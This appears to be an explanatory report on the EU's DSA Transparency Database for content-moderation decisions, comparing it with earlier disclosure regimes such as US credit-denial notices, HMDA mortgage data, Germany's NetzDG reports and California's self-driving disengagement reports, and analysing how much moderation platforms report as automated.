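# What large-scale logs of automated decisions reveal about accountability for AI judgments

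## What a decision log contains and what accountability asks of it

A decision log contains a record of each decision an organisation makes, kept so that others can review it. When software makes the decisions, a log can grow by millions of entries a day. The largest public log is the European Union's Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, requires social networks, marketplaces, app stores and similar platforms to tell users why they restricted a post or an account. Most platforms must also send each explanation, without personal data, to the database. Previously, outsiders relied mainly on transparency reports, in which platforms publish periodic totals. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automated Transparency* that these totals made individual decisions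 hard to study.

AI companies make comparable decisions whenever a model refuses a request or a safety system halts an AI agent mid-task. A log of those decisions might help outsiders hold the companies to account, or it might fill up with text that nobody uses. Three years of entries in the European database offer some evidence of which is more likely.

### One removed post

A hypothetical beekeeper in Slovenia posts about lighting a bee smoker, a hand-held can whose smoke calms a hive. A classifier for tobacco promotion flags the post, and the platform's software removes it a minute later without human review. The removal is a mistake, but the platform must still send the beekeeper a statement of reasons, the DSA's term for the explanation, and submit an entry to the database.

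The entry follows a fixed form, which the European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out field by field. The Commission last revised it in July 2025, and Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, counts 35 attributes in it. These are the ones that matter most for the beekeeper:

| Field | Entry for the removed post | What the form allows |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content | Seven kinds of visibility restriction, or a restriction of payments, service or account |
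| Facts relied on | "Automated review found text promoting a smoking product" | Required free text, up to 5,000 characters |
| Ground | Terms and conditions, rule 4.2 on tobacco | Either illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms, with a reference of up to 500 characters |
| Explanation | "The content breaches our tobacco rule" | Free text, up to 2,000 characters |
| Category | Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products | One of 16 main categories |
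| Territory | All 27 EU countries | Any of 30 countries in the European Economic Area |
| Dates | Posted and removed on 3 November 2026, no end date | A blank end date means an indefinite restriction |
| Source | The platform's own initiative | Own initiative, or one of three kinds of notice from outside |
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes or no |
| Automated decision | Fully automated | Fully, partially or not automated |

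The last two rows record different uses of automation. Software may flag a post that a person then removes, or remove a post that a person reported. An automation rate, the share of logged decisions that platforms mark as automated, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two fields it comes from.

Platforms have considerable discretion in how they fill in the form. The beekeeper's removal would fit just as well under "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and a researcher counting tobacco cases would then miss it. Kaushal and colleagues examined the January 2024 version and found that, of its 33 attributes, eight were always mandatory, eleven were mandatory under certain conditions and eight were optional. The documentation was unclear about the other six.

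### Who owes reasons, and to whom

Two articles of the DSA create the two documents, and they bind different companies. Article 17 of the adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2022) covers every hosting service, even those run by the smallest firms. A hosting service is any service that stores information for its users, including cloud storage and web hosts. The article applies when the service restricts payments, an account, the service itself or the visibility of content because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The service must give the user the statement no later than the day the restriction starts.

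Article 24(5) covers only online platforms, the hosting services that also spread users' content to the public. They must submit their decisions and statements to the Commission "without undue delay". Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises unless they run a very large platform, one with at least 45 million users in the EU. A small beekeeping forum would still owe its member an explanation, but the public would not see it. The very large platforms began submitting in September 2023, and the rest had to do so from February 2024.

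*Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) lists three exceptions to Article 17. A service does not have to issue a statement of reasons when the content is deceptive, high-volume and commercial (roughly, spam), when a national authority has ordered the restriction under the DSA's own procedure, or when the service has no electronic contact details for the user. Husovec also notes that the article does not prohibit platforms from issuing statements automatically, and expects the bigger platforms to do so, which means the software that removed the beekeeper's post can also write the reasons.

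Under Article 17, the beekeeper's statement must set out the ways to contest the decision, and it must be specific enough for the beekeeper to use them. The public database has no field for this information. The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that redress options are relevant only to the person who receives the statement. That is a fair reason to leave out the route of appeal, but the database also has no field for the result of an appeal. If the platform restores the post a week later, the entry won't show that the removal was a mistake. Reversals appear only as totals in the transparency reports.

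The database also leaves out the post itself, because the Commission does not collect moderated content. Platforms must also remove personal data before they submit an entry. Researchers may request the content through a separate procedure under Article 40. Anyone else who opens the entry learns that the platform found text promoting a smoking product, but cannot find out about the pine needles.

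### How large the database is

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026, according to Brandes. The front page counts only the last 180 days, and the search page drops entries after the same period. That is about 26 million statements a day. The number received since 2023 must be several times larger, because the public dashboard already held nearly 3.5 billion by February 2024, over 2.8 billion of them from Google Shopping, as the US privacy organisation EPIC reported.

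It is less clear how long an individual entry stays public, because two European Commission documents differ. Under the *Data Retention Policy* (2024), the daily download files move to internal storage after 540 days, and only the dashboard's totals stay public, for five years. The *Explore Data Overview* gives five years for the download files as well. If the 540-day limit applies, someone who looks into the beekeeper's case in 2029 will find it only as part of a total. The "light" version of each daily file, which is quicker to handle, omits the facts, the explanations and the territory, so an analyst who uses it can count decisions but cannot read the reasons for them.

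### Why publication is not yet accountability

The Commission built the database to "enable scrutiny" of moderation decisions (DSA, recital 66). Kaushal and colleagues note that such measures assume transparency is the most direct way to accountability. Whether this is true depends on what accountability means. Most work on algorithms borrows its definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) treats it as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a regulator, a court or some other body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

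A public entry completes only the first step of that relationship, in which the platform informs somebody. A journalist who reads the entry about the bee smoker cannot make the platform answer questions about it, and the platform loses nothing by staying silent. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that those who follow Bovens consider transparency and explanation necessary but not sufficient for accountability. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) proposes adding the public to the relationship, alongside the actor and the forum, as a third party that often needs the courts to press its demands.

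The DSA does provide forums with more power than a reader of the database has. The beekeeper can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months, and the platform must not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. If the platform rejects it, the beekeeper can go to court or take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, whose decision does not bind the platform. National regulators, and the Commission for very large platforms, can investigate and sanction a platform that fails to submit its statements. Somebody still has to read the entries, find something wrong and bring it to a body that can act, because a new entry in the database does not start any of these processes by itself.

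### What to ask of a record

Four tests follow, and each needs different evidence.

A log is complete if it contains every decision that belongs in it. Brandes cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues that nobody can establish this from records written only by the audited party, so an auditor needs a count from another source. Under the DSA, it is also hard to tell which decisions belong in the log. Husovec argues that a platform owes individual reasons when it demotes specific items, for instance by importing a blacklist, but only a general disclosure when it tunes its ranking against violent content as a class. Platforms have also disagreed on whether labelling a post counts as a restriction, though the current form has an option for it. Decisions to leave a post up after a complaint fall outside the log because Article 17 concerns restrictions, so the person who complained learns the outcome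 but the public does not.

A record has fidelity if its account of the decision is true. The cited rule must be the one the platform applied, and the stated facts must be the ones it relied on. Automation can make this harder to achieve. The classifier in the beekeeper's case may have reacted to the single word "smoker", while the platform's template produces a sentence about promotion. To show how hard it is to tell from a record alone whether it is true, Brandes wrote a record of a disputed labelling decision and then falsified it, turning a dissenting vote into agreement and calling the result unanimous. The false version passed all four of the automatic checks Brandes had designed. Only a comparison with a log that the decider had not written would have exposed it. In a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, which Brandes cites, some described colleagues who adjusted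 or falsified records.

A record is adequate if it is specific enough for a reader to understand the decision and challenge it. Software can confirm that a field contains text, but a reader has to judge whether the same text would fit a million other removals. "The content breaches our tobacco rule" is boilerplate in this sense, and most of the 25 real statements that Brandes read had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. Brandes also checked the form itself against ten questions that a reader would need answered to explain a decision, see how far it reaches, repeat it and contest it. The form's fields cover four in full (who decided, on what material, under which rule and with what result) and two in part. It has no place for why the matter was in doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could re-derive the decision, or how to challenge it. One person did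 the grading and corrected three of the grades, so the exact tally deserves less weight than the gaps, which anyone can confirm from the list of fields.

The remaining test is whether someone with power to act uses the record after publication, which is the role of Bovens's forum. Without such use, a log could pass the other three tests and still change nothing.

Brandes calls a record sufficient when it is both adequate and true, but a sufficient record can still document a wrong decision. Suppose the platform had written, "Removed under rule 4.2, promotion of tobacco, because the text explains how to light a smoker with pine needles." That reason is true and specific, and any reader can see the mistake. Brandes constructed a more technical example, in which a system meant to flag changes made to a registered clinical trial after enrolment has begun wrongly flags an earlier change. Its record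 correctly lists the date of the change and the date enrolment began, so a reader who applies the rule again gets a different answer. EU courts likewise treat missing or inadequate reasons as a defect distinct from an unlawful decision.

### Two meanings of consistency

People who complain that moderation data are inconsistent may mean either of two things. One is that two records of the same decisions give different counts or descriptions. If the database holds 10,000 tobacco removals for a month and the platform's transparency report gives 14,000 for the same month and countries, either at least one figure is wrong or the two count different things. In July 2025 the Commission aligned the database form with new templates for the reports, partly to make such comparisons possible.

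The other problem is unequal treatment, where similar cases get different decisions. Suppose the classifier removes posts about bee smokers in Slovenian but leaves the same posts up in English. The platform could log every removal truthfully and report matching totals, so its records would agree while Slovenian beekeepers kept losing their posts. A platform can also treat posts equally but miscount its decisions. An outsider can check whether the records agree by comparing two sets of published figures. Testing for equal treatment requires the posts themselves, including those the platform left up, and the database contains none of them.

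## Credit denials, mortgage registers, deletion reports and self-driving tests before 2023

Lawmakers tried to make organisations explain or count their decisions long before the DSA. Four such duties produced records of very different value. US lenders have had to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down since the 1970s, and US mortgage lenders also keep a register of applications, including the ones they approve. Germany made social networks report how they handled complaints about illegal posts. California made companies report each time a test driver had to take over from a self-driving car.

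### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in US lending. Under the Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or explain how to get them. Congress hoped that requiring reasons would make it harder for lenders to discriminate and show applicants what to improve. A lender can't meet this requirement by writing that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

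Regulation B includes a sample form on which the lender ticks its reasons for denying credit. The list has about two dozen entries, such as "length of employment", "limited credit experience" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and ends with a blank line for anything else. The official commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

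When a lender uses a credit score, it has to work backwards from the number to the reasons. The commentary describes two ways to do this. In both, the lender compares the points an applicant earned on each factor with an average, then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average can come from applicants who only just passed or from all applicants. Suppose a lender requires 200 points and a hypothetical applicant has 185:

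| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 72 | −2 | 85 | −15 |
| Card balances | 30 | 48 | −18 | 50 | −20 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 45 | −10 | 65 | −30 |
| Recent credit applications | 50 | 37 | +13 | 40 | +10 |
| Total | 185 | 202 | −17 | 240 | −55 |

This applicant's main problem is card balances when compared with people who barely passed, but length of credit history when compared with all applicants. Both answers accurately reflect the score and are acceptable under the regulation. They differ in what the applicant can do about them, because someone can pay down a card balance this month but has to wait for a credit history to get longer.

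Machine-learning models make the reasons for a credit denial harder to identify. The same fact can raise one applicant's score and lower another's, depending on the rest of the file, so there may be no fixed points to compare. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which explains how the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets the law, says lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It also warns that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that a lender must be able to check the approximation.

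A second CFPB circular, issued in 2023 and printed in the Federal Register (2024) the following April, dealt with lenders' use of stock reasons from the sample form. Some lenders now use data that the form does not cover, such as what a customer buys and where. The CFPB said that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the form if that item does not describe the real reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit line because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender should describe the behaviour that counted against the customer.

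The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to a list kept by NCLC, a US consumer law centre. It was one of 67 guidance documents the agency withdrew together. The law firm Krieg DeVault describes a policy of reissuing guidance only where this would make compliance less burdensome. Lenders must still give specific reasons, whatever the status of either circular, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. But the withdrawal removed a clear public statement of how the agency would apply the duty to algorithms.

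Even an excellent notice is sent to only one applicant. If it gives "income insufficient" as the reason, the applicant cannot see whether the lender approved other people with the same income.

### The mortgage register

For mortgages, outsiders can make something closer to that comparison. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 originally required lenders to disclose where they made their loans, so that the public could judge whether they were serving local housing needs. Congress later extended it to individual applications, and from 1990 the register recorded each applicant's race, sex and income and what the lender did with the application. Because the register included approvals as well as denials, anyone could calculate a denial rate for each group.

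Federal Reserve Board analyses of national data for 1990 and 1991 drew immediate attention. They showed that lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants at roughly twice the rate of white applicants (Avery, Beeson and Sniderman, 1993, *Home Mortgage Lending by the Numbers*). According to the Boston Fed (2020), the Federal Reserve's regional bank for New England, lenders replied that the register left out facts they used, including credit histories, debt burdens and the size of the loan relative to the value of the property. This objection was serious because a lender that applied one debt rule to everybody would still deny more minority applicants if they had heavier debts on average.

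Economists at the Boston Fed set out to test it in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992), starting with the 1990 register for the Boston area. With the help of other regulators, they asked lenders for 38 further pieces of information on each application in their sample, which included all of the roughly 1,200 applications for conventional mortgages from Black and Hispanic people and a random selection of about 3,300 from white people.

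They then estimated how each characteristic affected the probability of a denial, p. In simplified form, their model was

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + c·m

Here the x terms are facts such as debt and credit history, and m is 1 for a Black or Hispanic applicant and 0 for a white one. If the lenders were right, c should fall to about zero once the model included the missing facts, because race would no longer help explain the decisions.

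Minority applicants did have greater debt burdens and weaker credit histories on average. When Munnell and colleagues included the added variables, the ratio of minority to white denial rates fell from 2.7 to 1 to roughly 1.6 to 1, so the lenders' explanation accounted for about two-thirds of the excess. They estimated that minority applicants with the same economic and property characteristics as white applicants would have had a denial rate of 17%, compared with 11% for the white applicants.

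Critics attacked the study's data and its model, and the Boston Fed published a reply in 1995. After re-examining the economic factors, *Mortgage Lending in Boston?* still reported a significant effect of race. The estimate is an average over many lenders, so it cannot show that any single denial was discriminatory, and some other unmeasured factor could in principle explain part of the remaining effect. But the variables that lenders thought were missing did not fully explain the racial gap in denials.

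The register showed the gap and listed applications the economists could ask about, but it could not have settled the dispute by itself because the lenders still held the files.

### Germany's deletion reports

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took effect in October 2017. It applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany and gave them 24 hours after a complaint to remove a clearly illegal post, and generally seven days for other illegal posts. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months with the number of complaints by reason, the number that led to a removal and the time each removal took. Germany's federal government noted in its evaluation of the law that the public previously could not find out how many such complaints the networks received (Bundesregierung, 2020).

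The first figures, for the first half of 2018, were hard to believe: Facebook reported 886 complaints and Twitter 264,818, while YouTube reported complaints about 214,827 items. They appear in the Bundesregierung's *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (2021), a reply to questions from members of parliament.

Users could report several posts in one message, and some networks counted messages while others counted posts. Facebook's 886 complaints covered 1,704 posts, so counting messages roughly halved its figure. That difference is far too small to explain the gap with YouTube, whose count of items was still about 126 times as large as Facebook's.

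How users submitted complaints probably mattered much more. Facebook kept its "flag" button for breaches of its own rules and added a separate form for complaints under the NetzDG. It reported only complaints made through the form, so when a user flagged an illegal post with the button, the report did not include that complaint. YouTube and Twitter built the NetzDG complaint into their ordinary reporting process, where users could choose it.

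The number of removals "under the NetzDG" also depended on which rules a network checked first. Most networks checked a reported post against their own rules and turned to German criminal law only if it passed, so a post that broke both would count as a breach of the network's rules. YouTube was unusual in reporting the two kinds of removal separately from the start. It attributed 27.7% of its removals to the NetzDG in the first half of 2018 but only 2.5% in the second half of 2020, although total removals rose from 58,297 to 73,477. These figures are consistent with either a fall in illegal posts or YouTube removing more of them under its own rules first.

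On 2 July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law, fined Facebook €2 million over its first report. The office's president explained the reasons to parliament in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung am 17. Juni 2020* (Friehe, 2020). According to this statement, the report reflected only a small part of the complaints Facebook had received, because the company counted only those from a form that was relatively hidden and hard to use. The office also objected to what Facebook had disclosed about its moderators' training and its feedback to users. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) puts the fine at €9 million, but the office's own figure is €2 million.

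Facebook contested the fine, which was still not final in mid-2020. It argued that the law was unclear, as DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019) reported. This argument had some merit. The Federal Office of Justice accepted that the NetzDG did not expressly rule out separate reporting routes, and the government's evaluation suggested that a clearer legal definition of a complaint could help.

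The office's attention improved the reports. It found the first round inadequate on almost every required item and opened proceedings against every network that had published a report. Friehe reports that several networks then disclosed considerably more. The office was less able to verify what they disclosed. For example, it could check whether a report described how the network notified users of decisions, but had no way to confirm that the description was accurate.

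In one case the evaluation could compare two accounts, though the second came from a survey and not from the transparency reports. Several networks said that in many periods they had answered more than half of German law enforcement's requests for user information. Law enforcement authorities put the share at 5% to 10%.

The reports also did not settle the main argument about the law. Critics had feared that the threat of fines of up to €50 million would push networks to delete legal posts. The government concluded that networks were not simply accepting every complaint, because they removed only about 20% of reported posts. That is a fair inference from the removal rate, but it doesn't establish whether the removed posts were illegal. The Bundesregierung's *Stand des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes und Digital Services Acts* (2022) acknowledges that a separate study by the law professor Marc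 Liesching and others, which also considered removals under the networks' own rules, found signs of excessive deletion. The reports also did not compare automated removals with those that followed a complaint, a gap that the DSA database's two automation fields partly fill.

### Takeovers in self-driving tests

California's reports on self-driving tests looked more like a decision log. In the years before 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to file a yearly list of "disengagements". These were cases where the self-driving mode switched off because the technology had failed, or where safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For each one, the company gave the date, the type of road, who or what had initiated it and a description of the cause. It also reported how many miles its cars had driven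 in self-driving mode.

The descriptions soon filled with stock phrases. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, used labels such as "perception discrepancy" and "unwanted maneuver of the vehicle" for many separate events. Readers cannot tell from either label whether a car braked for a plastic bag or failed to detect a cyclist.

The numbers were easier to use than the words, and the press used them to rank the companies by miles driven per disengagement. Suppose one company drives 10,000 miles on quiet suburban streets with one takeover, and another drives 10,000 miles in central San Francisco with 20. The first company scores 20 times better, though its cars might do worse than the second company's in the city centre. The ranking also penalised caution, because a driver who took over early added to the count, while one who waited to see what the car would do might not.

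Companies had to judge for themselves which takeovers safety had required, so their reports could diverge in the same way as the German ones. During 2018 Apple went from counting nearly every takeover to counting only those it considered important for safety. Its reported takeover rate improved enormously, and the change in definition was enough to produce most of that improvement even if the cars were no better.

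### Outcomes, comparable cases and a body that follows up

Outsiders learned the most from the mortgage register. It recorded both approvals and denials, with enough information to begin comparing similar applicants. When that information proved incomplete, a public body asked the lenders for more. Each of the other three records lacked at least one of these advantages. A rejected borrower sees only their own outcome, so they cannot compare it with others. The California DMV's form for self-driving tests did not collect the information about routes and drivers' instructions needed for a fair comparison.

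Germany's regulator had the power to fine and so obtained fuller reports, but they did not contain comparable cases. An earlier test by jugendschutz.net, a German youth protection organisation, shows how much such cases can add. In 2016 and 2017 it tested how three networks handled complaints about illegal posts. When the complaints came from ordinary user accounts, YouTube removed the illegal content in 90% of cases, Facebook in 39% and Twitter in 1%. When the organisation then reported the same content under its own name, the networks eventually removed nearly all of it.

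The content was the same in both rounds, which suggests that the difference came from who was complaining. The later NetzDG reports separated complaints by users from complaints by official reporting bodies, but the two groups could have been complaining about quite different posts, so readers could not have used those reports to repeat the test. They could not have used the DSA database either, because it omits the posts that platforms left up.

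## How much moderation platforms reported as automated, 2023 to 2025

The DSA database allowed outsiders to count individual decisions across companies and see how many each company attributed to software. Four research groups did this for the database's first months. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed two months of statements from eight social networks: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2024) covered 60 days from the same networks, extended to 100 days in the version published in 2025. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) covered four months. Kaushal and colleagues covered only ten days but included every very large platform that was submitting statements, so their sample also contains shops, app stores and a map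 service.

| Study | Period | Statements | Platforms | Main result on automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drolsbach and Pröllochs | 25 September to 25 November 2023 | 156 million | Eight social networks | Software detected 89% of the items and fully decided 61% |
| Trujillo and colleagues | 25 September to 23 November 2023, later extended to 2 January 2024 | 195.61 million, later 353.12 million | The same eight | TikTok reported full automation for 92% of its statements, X for none |
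| Kaushal and colleagues | 19 to 28 November 2023 | 131 million | All very large platforms then submitting | Google Shopping, TikTok, Google Maps and AliExpress fully automated most or all of their decisions |
| Papaevangelou and Votta | 25 September 2023 to 25 January 2024 | 439 million | The same eight | Automated detection went with faster decisions |

The four studies use heavily overlapping samples, so they do not independently confirm one another. All four also depend on what the platforms chose to report.

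The studies by Drolsbach and Pröllochs and by Trujillo and colleagues cover almost the same weeks but differ by about 40 million statements. Drolsbach and Pröllochs left out content posted before 25 August 2023, when the DSA's obligations began to apply to these platforms, which removed many decisions made long after posting. Pinterest often acted on old posts, so it has only 12.5 million statements in their study, compared with 37.4 million in the 60-day sample of Trujillo and colleagues. TikTok usually acted within a day, so its count barely changed, and its share of all statements was 64% in Drolsbach and Pröllochs and 53% in Trujillo and colleagues. This difference affects the overall automation rate because TikTok automated far more of its decisions than the other networks.

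### Detection and decision

Platforms must fill in two automation fields, one for detection and one for the decision. The European Commission's description of the fields does not define a "partially automated" decision.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that platforms reported automated detection for 89.45% of the items they restricted. Platforms reported 60.67% of the decisions as fully automated, 31.48% as partially automated and 7.74% as not automated. A single automation rate could therefore be 89%, 61% or 92%, depending on whether it counts automated detection, fully automated decisions, or fully and partially automated decisions together.

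The fields for automated detection and automated decisions are related, but one does not reliably predict the other. In the sample, software had detected more than 99% of the items it decided on by itself and 72% of the items people decided on without its help in the decision. A platform could therefore have people make every decision and still depend on software to choose which posts they see.

The label "partially" is harder to interpret. In the database, Facebook reported none of its decisions as fully automated and nearly all of them as partially automated. Yet in its transparency report for April to September 2023, it said it had automatically removed 46.7 million pieces of unpaid content, or 94% of all such removals. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta, which owns Facebook, may have chosen "partially" because its staff check the accuracy of the automated systems. They disagree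 with that choice because nobody takes part in the individual removal. Theirs is the more natural reading, since the field describes a single decision. TikTok's figures differed in the opposite direction, with automatic removals making up 45% of removed content other than ads in its report for September 2023, but 95% in the database for a partly overlapping period.

A comparison between TikTok's high rate of full automation and Facebook's rate of zero therefore partly measures how two companies interpreted a word.

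### Rates by platform and type of content

The platforms reported very different arrangements, though the caution above applies. The table shows each platform's most common arrangement in the 100-day sample of Trujillo and colleagues, and how soon the platform acted after the content appeared.

| Platform | Most common combination | Share of statements | Time from posting to restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
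| TikTok | Automated detection, fully automated decision | 92% | 89% on the same day |
| Facebook | Automated detection, partially automated decision | 99% | 72% within a week |
| Instagram | Automated detection, partially automated decision | 93% | 82% within a week |
| Pinterest | Manual detection, partially automated decision | 98% | 71% after more than 30 days |
| LinkedIn | Automated detection, manual decision | 64% | 90% within a week |
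| YouTube | Automated detection, manual decision | 51% | 71% after more than 30 days |
| Snapchat | Manual detection, manual decision | 74% | 81% within a week |
| X | Manual detection, manual decision | 100% | 100% on the same day |

Pinterest's combination looks backwards, but it could arise if a person identifies a forbidden image and software then restricts the copies.

TikTok largely determines any average across these networks. Drolsbach and Pröllochs counted about 95 million fully automated decisions. TikTok submitted 100 million statements in their sample, and if 92% of those were fully automated, it accounted for about 92 million of the 95 million. The other seven networks together would then have fully automated about 5% of their decisions. In the 100-day sample, where TikTok had a smaller share, the average for all eight is roughly 50% instead of 61%.

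Networks that submitted more statements per user also tended to report more automated decisions. Trujillo and colleagues scored each field from 0 to 1 and found that statements per user had a correlation of 0.9 with automated decisions but only 0.3 with automated detection. With only eight platforms, one extreme case such as TikTok can produce much of a correlation. Some link is still hard to avoid, because so many decisions are difficult to make by hand. TikTok reported 5,827 moderators in 2023. Based on Papaevangelou and Votta's four-month count, each moderator would have had to decide about 330 cases a day, with no days off, to do the work without automation.

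In the two-month sample, 39% of statements concerned restrictions on text, 24% on video and 7% on images. About 27% fell under "other", which included whole accounts, advertisements and Pinterest's pins.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs then estimated how the type of content affected the odds of a fully automated decision, holding constant the platform, the month of posting, the category of violation, the delay and whether software had detected the item. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds for text were about 1,159 times those for a mixed group made up of products, audio, synthetic media and "other" items. If one in 100 items in the mixed group received a fully automated decision, about 92 in 100 text items would. The odds were 3.2 times as high for images as for the mixed group, and about a third lower for video than for the mixed group.

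Full automation also varied by type of violation. It was most likely for "scope of platform service", a catch-all category that included age limits, regional requirements and goods a platform does not allow. The odds were 55 to 85 times lower for harmful speech, sexual content and violence, which is consistent with platforms keeping people involved in decisions that depend on context. Networks that never report full automation, such as Facebook and X, cannot contribute to these estimates, so the estimates mostly describe how TikTok divided the work between software and staff.

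### TikTok and X

The largest gap between networks was in how many statements they submitted. Papaevangelou and Votta counted 235,107,438 statements from TikTok and 608,168 from X over four months, although the two had about the same number of users in the EU:

TikTok: 235.1 million statements / 125 million users = 1.88 per user

X: 608,168 statements / 126.1 million users = 0.0048 per user

The ratio is about 390 to 1. It depends on who counts as a user, because many people read posts on X without logging in. Trujillo and colleagues counted only logged-in users, 61.3 million for X and 135.9 million for TikTok, and their figures give a ratio of about 180. Drolsbach and Pröllochs reported a ratio of more than 350, though the user numbers they list imply about 250. In later data from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), the ratio was about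 280, and Pinterest had overtaken TikTok as the network with the most statements per user.

These ratios don't show that TikTok was hundreds of times stricter than X. TikTok's users may break more rules, or it may restrict more of what they post. It may also record decisions about smaller items, since more than half of its statements concerned text, not videos. X may also have left some decisions out.

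There is good reason to suspect the last of these, because X's entries were odd in several ways. X reported using no automation, for detection or for decisions, in any of its statements. Volume alone does not rule this out, since X reported 2,496 moderators, and 608,168 decisions over four months comes to about two per moderator per day. X also attributed nearly every decision to an outside report. The categories that Papaevangelou and Votta list for content flagged by third parties add up to 99.9% of its statements.

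X's own transparency report, covering 28 August to 20 October 2023, contradicted this. X said that machine-learning models flagged content and sometimes acted on it without a human reviewer. It attributed 36.5% of its 56,000 actions against content and 74.3% of its 2 million actions against accounts to automated means.

Other fields made the entries harder to believe. X reported restricting every item on the day it was created, which would require a user to report each post and a moderator to reach it that same day. X labeled 99.8% of the items as synthetic media, a category meant for things like AI-generated images. It also gave illegality as the ground for every decision, but added a note to 43% of the same statements calling the problem a policy violation. The other networks cited their own terms in more than 99% of cases. Values this uniform look more like fixed settings in X's submission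 software than descriptions of individual cases, though nobody outside the company has shown that.

The totals did not match either. X's transparency report listed about 2.05 million actions in 54 days, but X submitted only 466,400 statements in the first 100 days of the database. If X had submitted statements at the rate in its report, the ratio of TikTok's statements to X's would fall from 390 to about 50.

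X may have lawfully omitted some of the missing statements. It gave platform manipulation and spam as the reason for 95% of its actions against accounts, and Article 17 exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content. But omitted spam can't be the only difference between the database and the report, which seem to count different things. The database contained about 333,000 visibility restrictions on X's content, several times the 56,000 actions against content in the report, even after allowing for the database's longer period.

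Papaevangelou and Votta concluded that X's data were unreliable, and Trujillo and colleagues expressed serious doubts about them. They were right about the automation fields, where X contradicted itself. In December 2023, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X that covered its moderation practices, among other matters.

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion statements that the same eight networks submitted between March and October 2024, and reported that concerns about transparency from the launch period persisted. They found no significant changes in moderation around the European Parliament elections that June, but could not tell whether the networks had changed nothing or the structure of the database hid the changes.

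### Speed and territory

Papaevangelou and Votta found that decisions were generally faster where more of the detection was automated. They plotted TikTok's and YouTube's decisions by country or region, comparing the degree of automated detection with the median number of days from posting to restriction. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. For TikTok's decisions specific to France, many of which began with manual detection, the median was more than 30 days.

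Automated detection does not guarantee speed. YouTube used software to detect at least 79% of the items it restricted, yet 71% of its restrictions came more than 30 days after the content was posted.

The delay is also only a rough measure of how quickly a platform works, because it starts when the content appears, not when somebody reports it. A moderator who answers a complaint within an hour can still produce a delay of three years if the video is that old. For an account, the delay may start on the day the user registered. Suspending an account opened in 2012 would then produce a delay of over a decade, and more than half of Facebook's statements concerned accounts.

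A comparison by Kaushal and colleagues has a similar problem. The average delay was 457.9 days for content posted before the database opened and 3.9 days for content posted afterwards. They describe this as a significant speeding up and suggest that platforms' practices had matured or that platforms were preparing to comply with the DSA. But the method would produce a large drop even if no platform had become faster, because content posted after the database opened on 25 September could be at most 64 days old when the sample ended on 28 November, while older content could date back many years.

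The data on territory are clearer. Papaevangelou and Votta found that 99.13% of decisions applied across the whole EU or the European Economic Area (EEA), which adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. That figure includes a large group of statements that named every EEA country except Iceland. Kaushal and colleagues, whose sample included marketplaces, found that 73% applied across the EEA and 16% across the EU. The hypothetical beekeeper's post about a bee smoker, which disappeared in all 27 EU countries at once, was typical in this respect.

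The remaining 0.87% in the four-month sample came to nearly 4 million decisions. Germany had the most decisions that applied only there (588,000), followed by France (432,000) and Italy (323,000). Only TikTok, YouTube and X varied their decisions much by country. These local decisions were more likely to start with a report from a person or an organisation than with automated detection. On YouTube, over 99% of the decisions that began with an outside report concerned intellectual property, where a copyright holder may have rights in only some countries.

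However, the territory a restriction covers is a poor guide to the language of the post. An EU-wide restriction may concern a post in Slovenian or in English, and none of the eight networks filled in the optional language field. Nobody can therefore calculate from these statements whether software decided a larger share of cases in languages with few moderators.

### Why marketplaces dominate the totals

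Most of the database comes from shopping platforms, not social media. In the ten days that Kaushal and colleagues studied, Google Shopping submitted 52.2% of all statements and Amazon 10.8%, compared with 17.1% for TikTok and 9.8% for Facebook. Many of Google Shopping's decisions were about how merchants presented their products, and the most common ground, at 37%, was promotional text over a product image.

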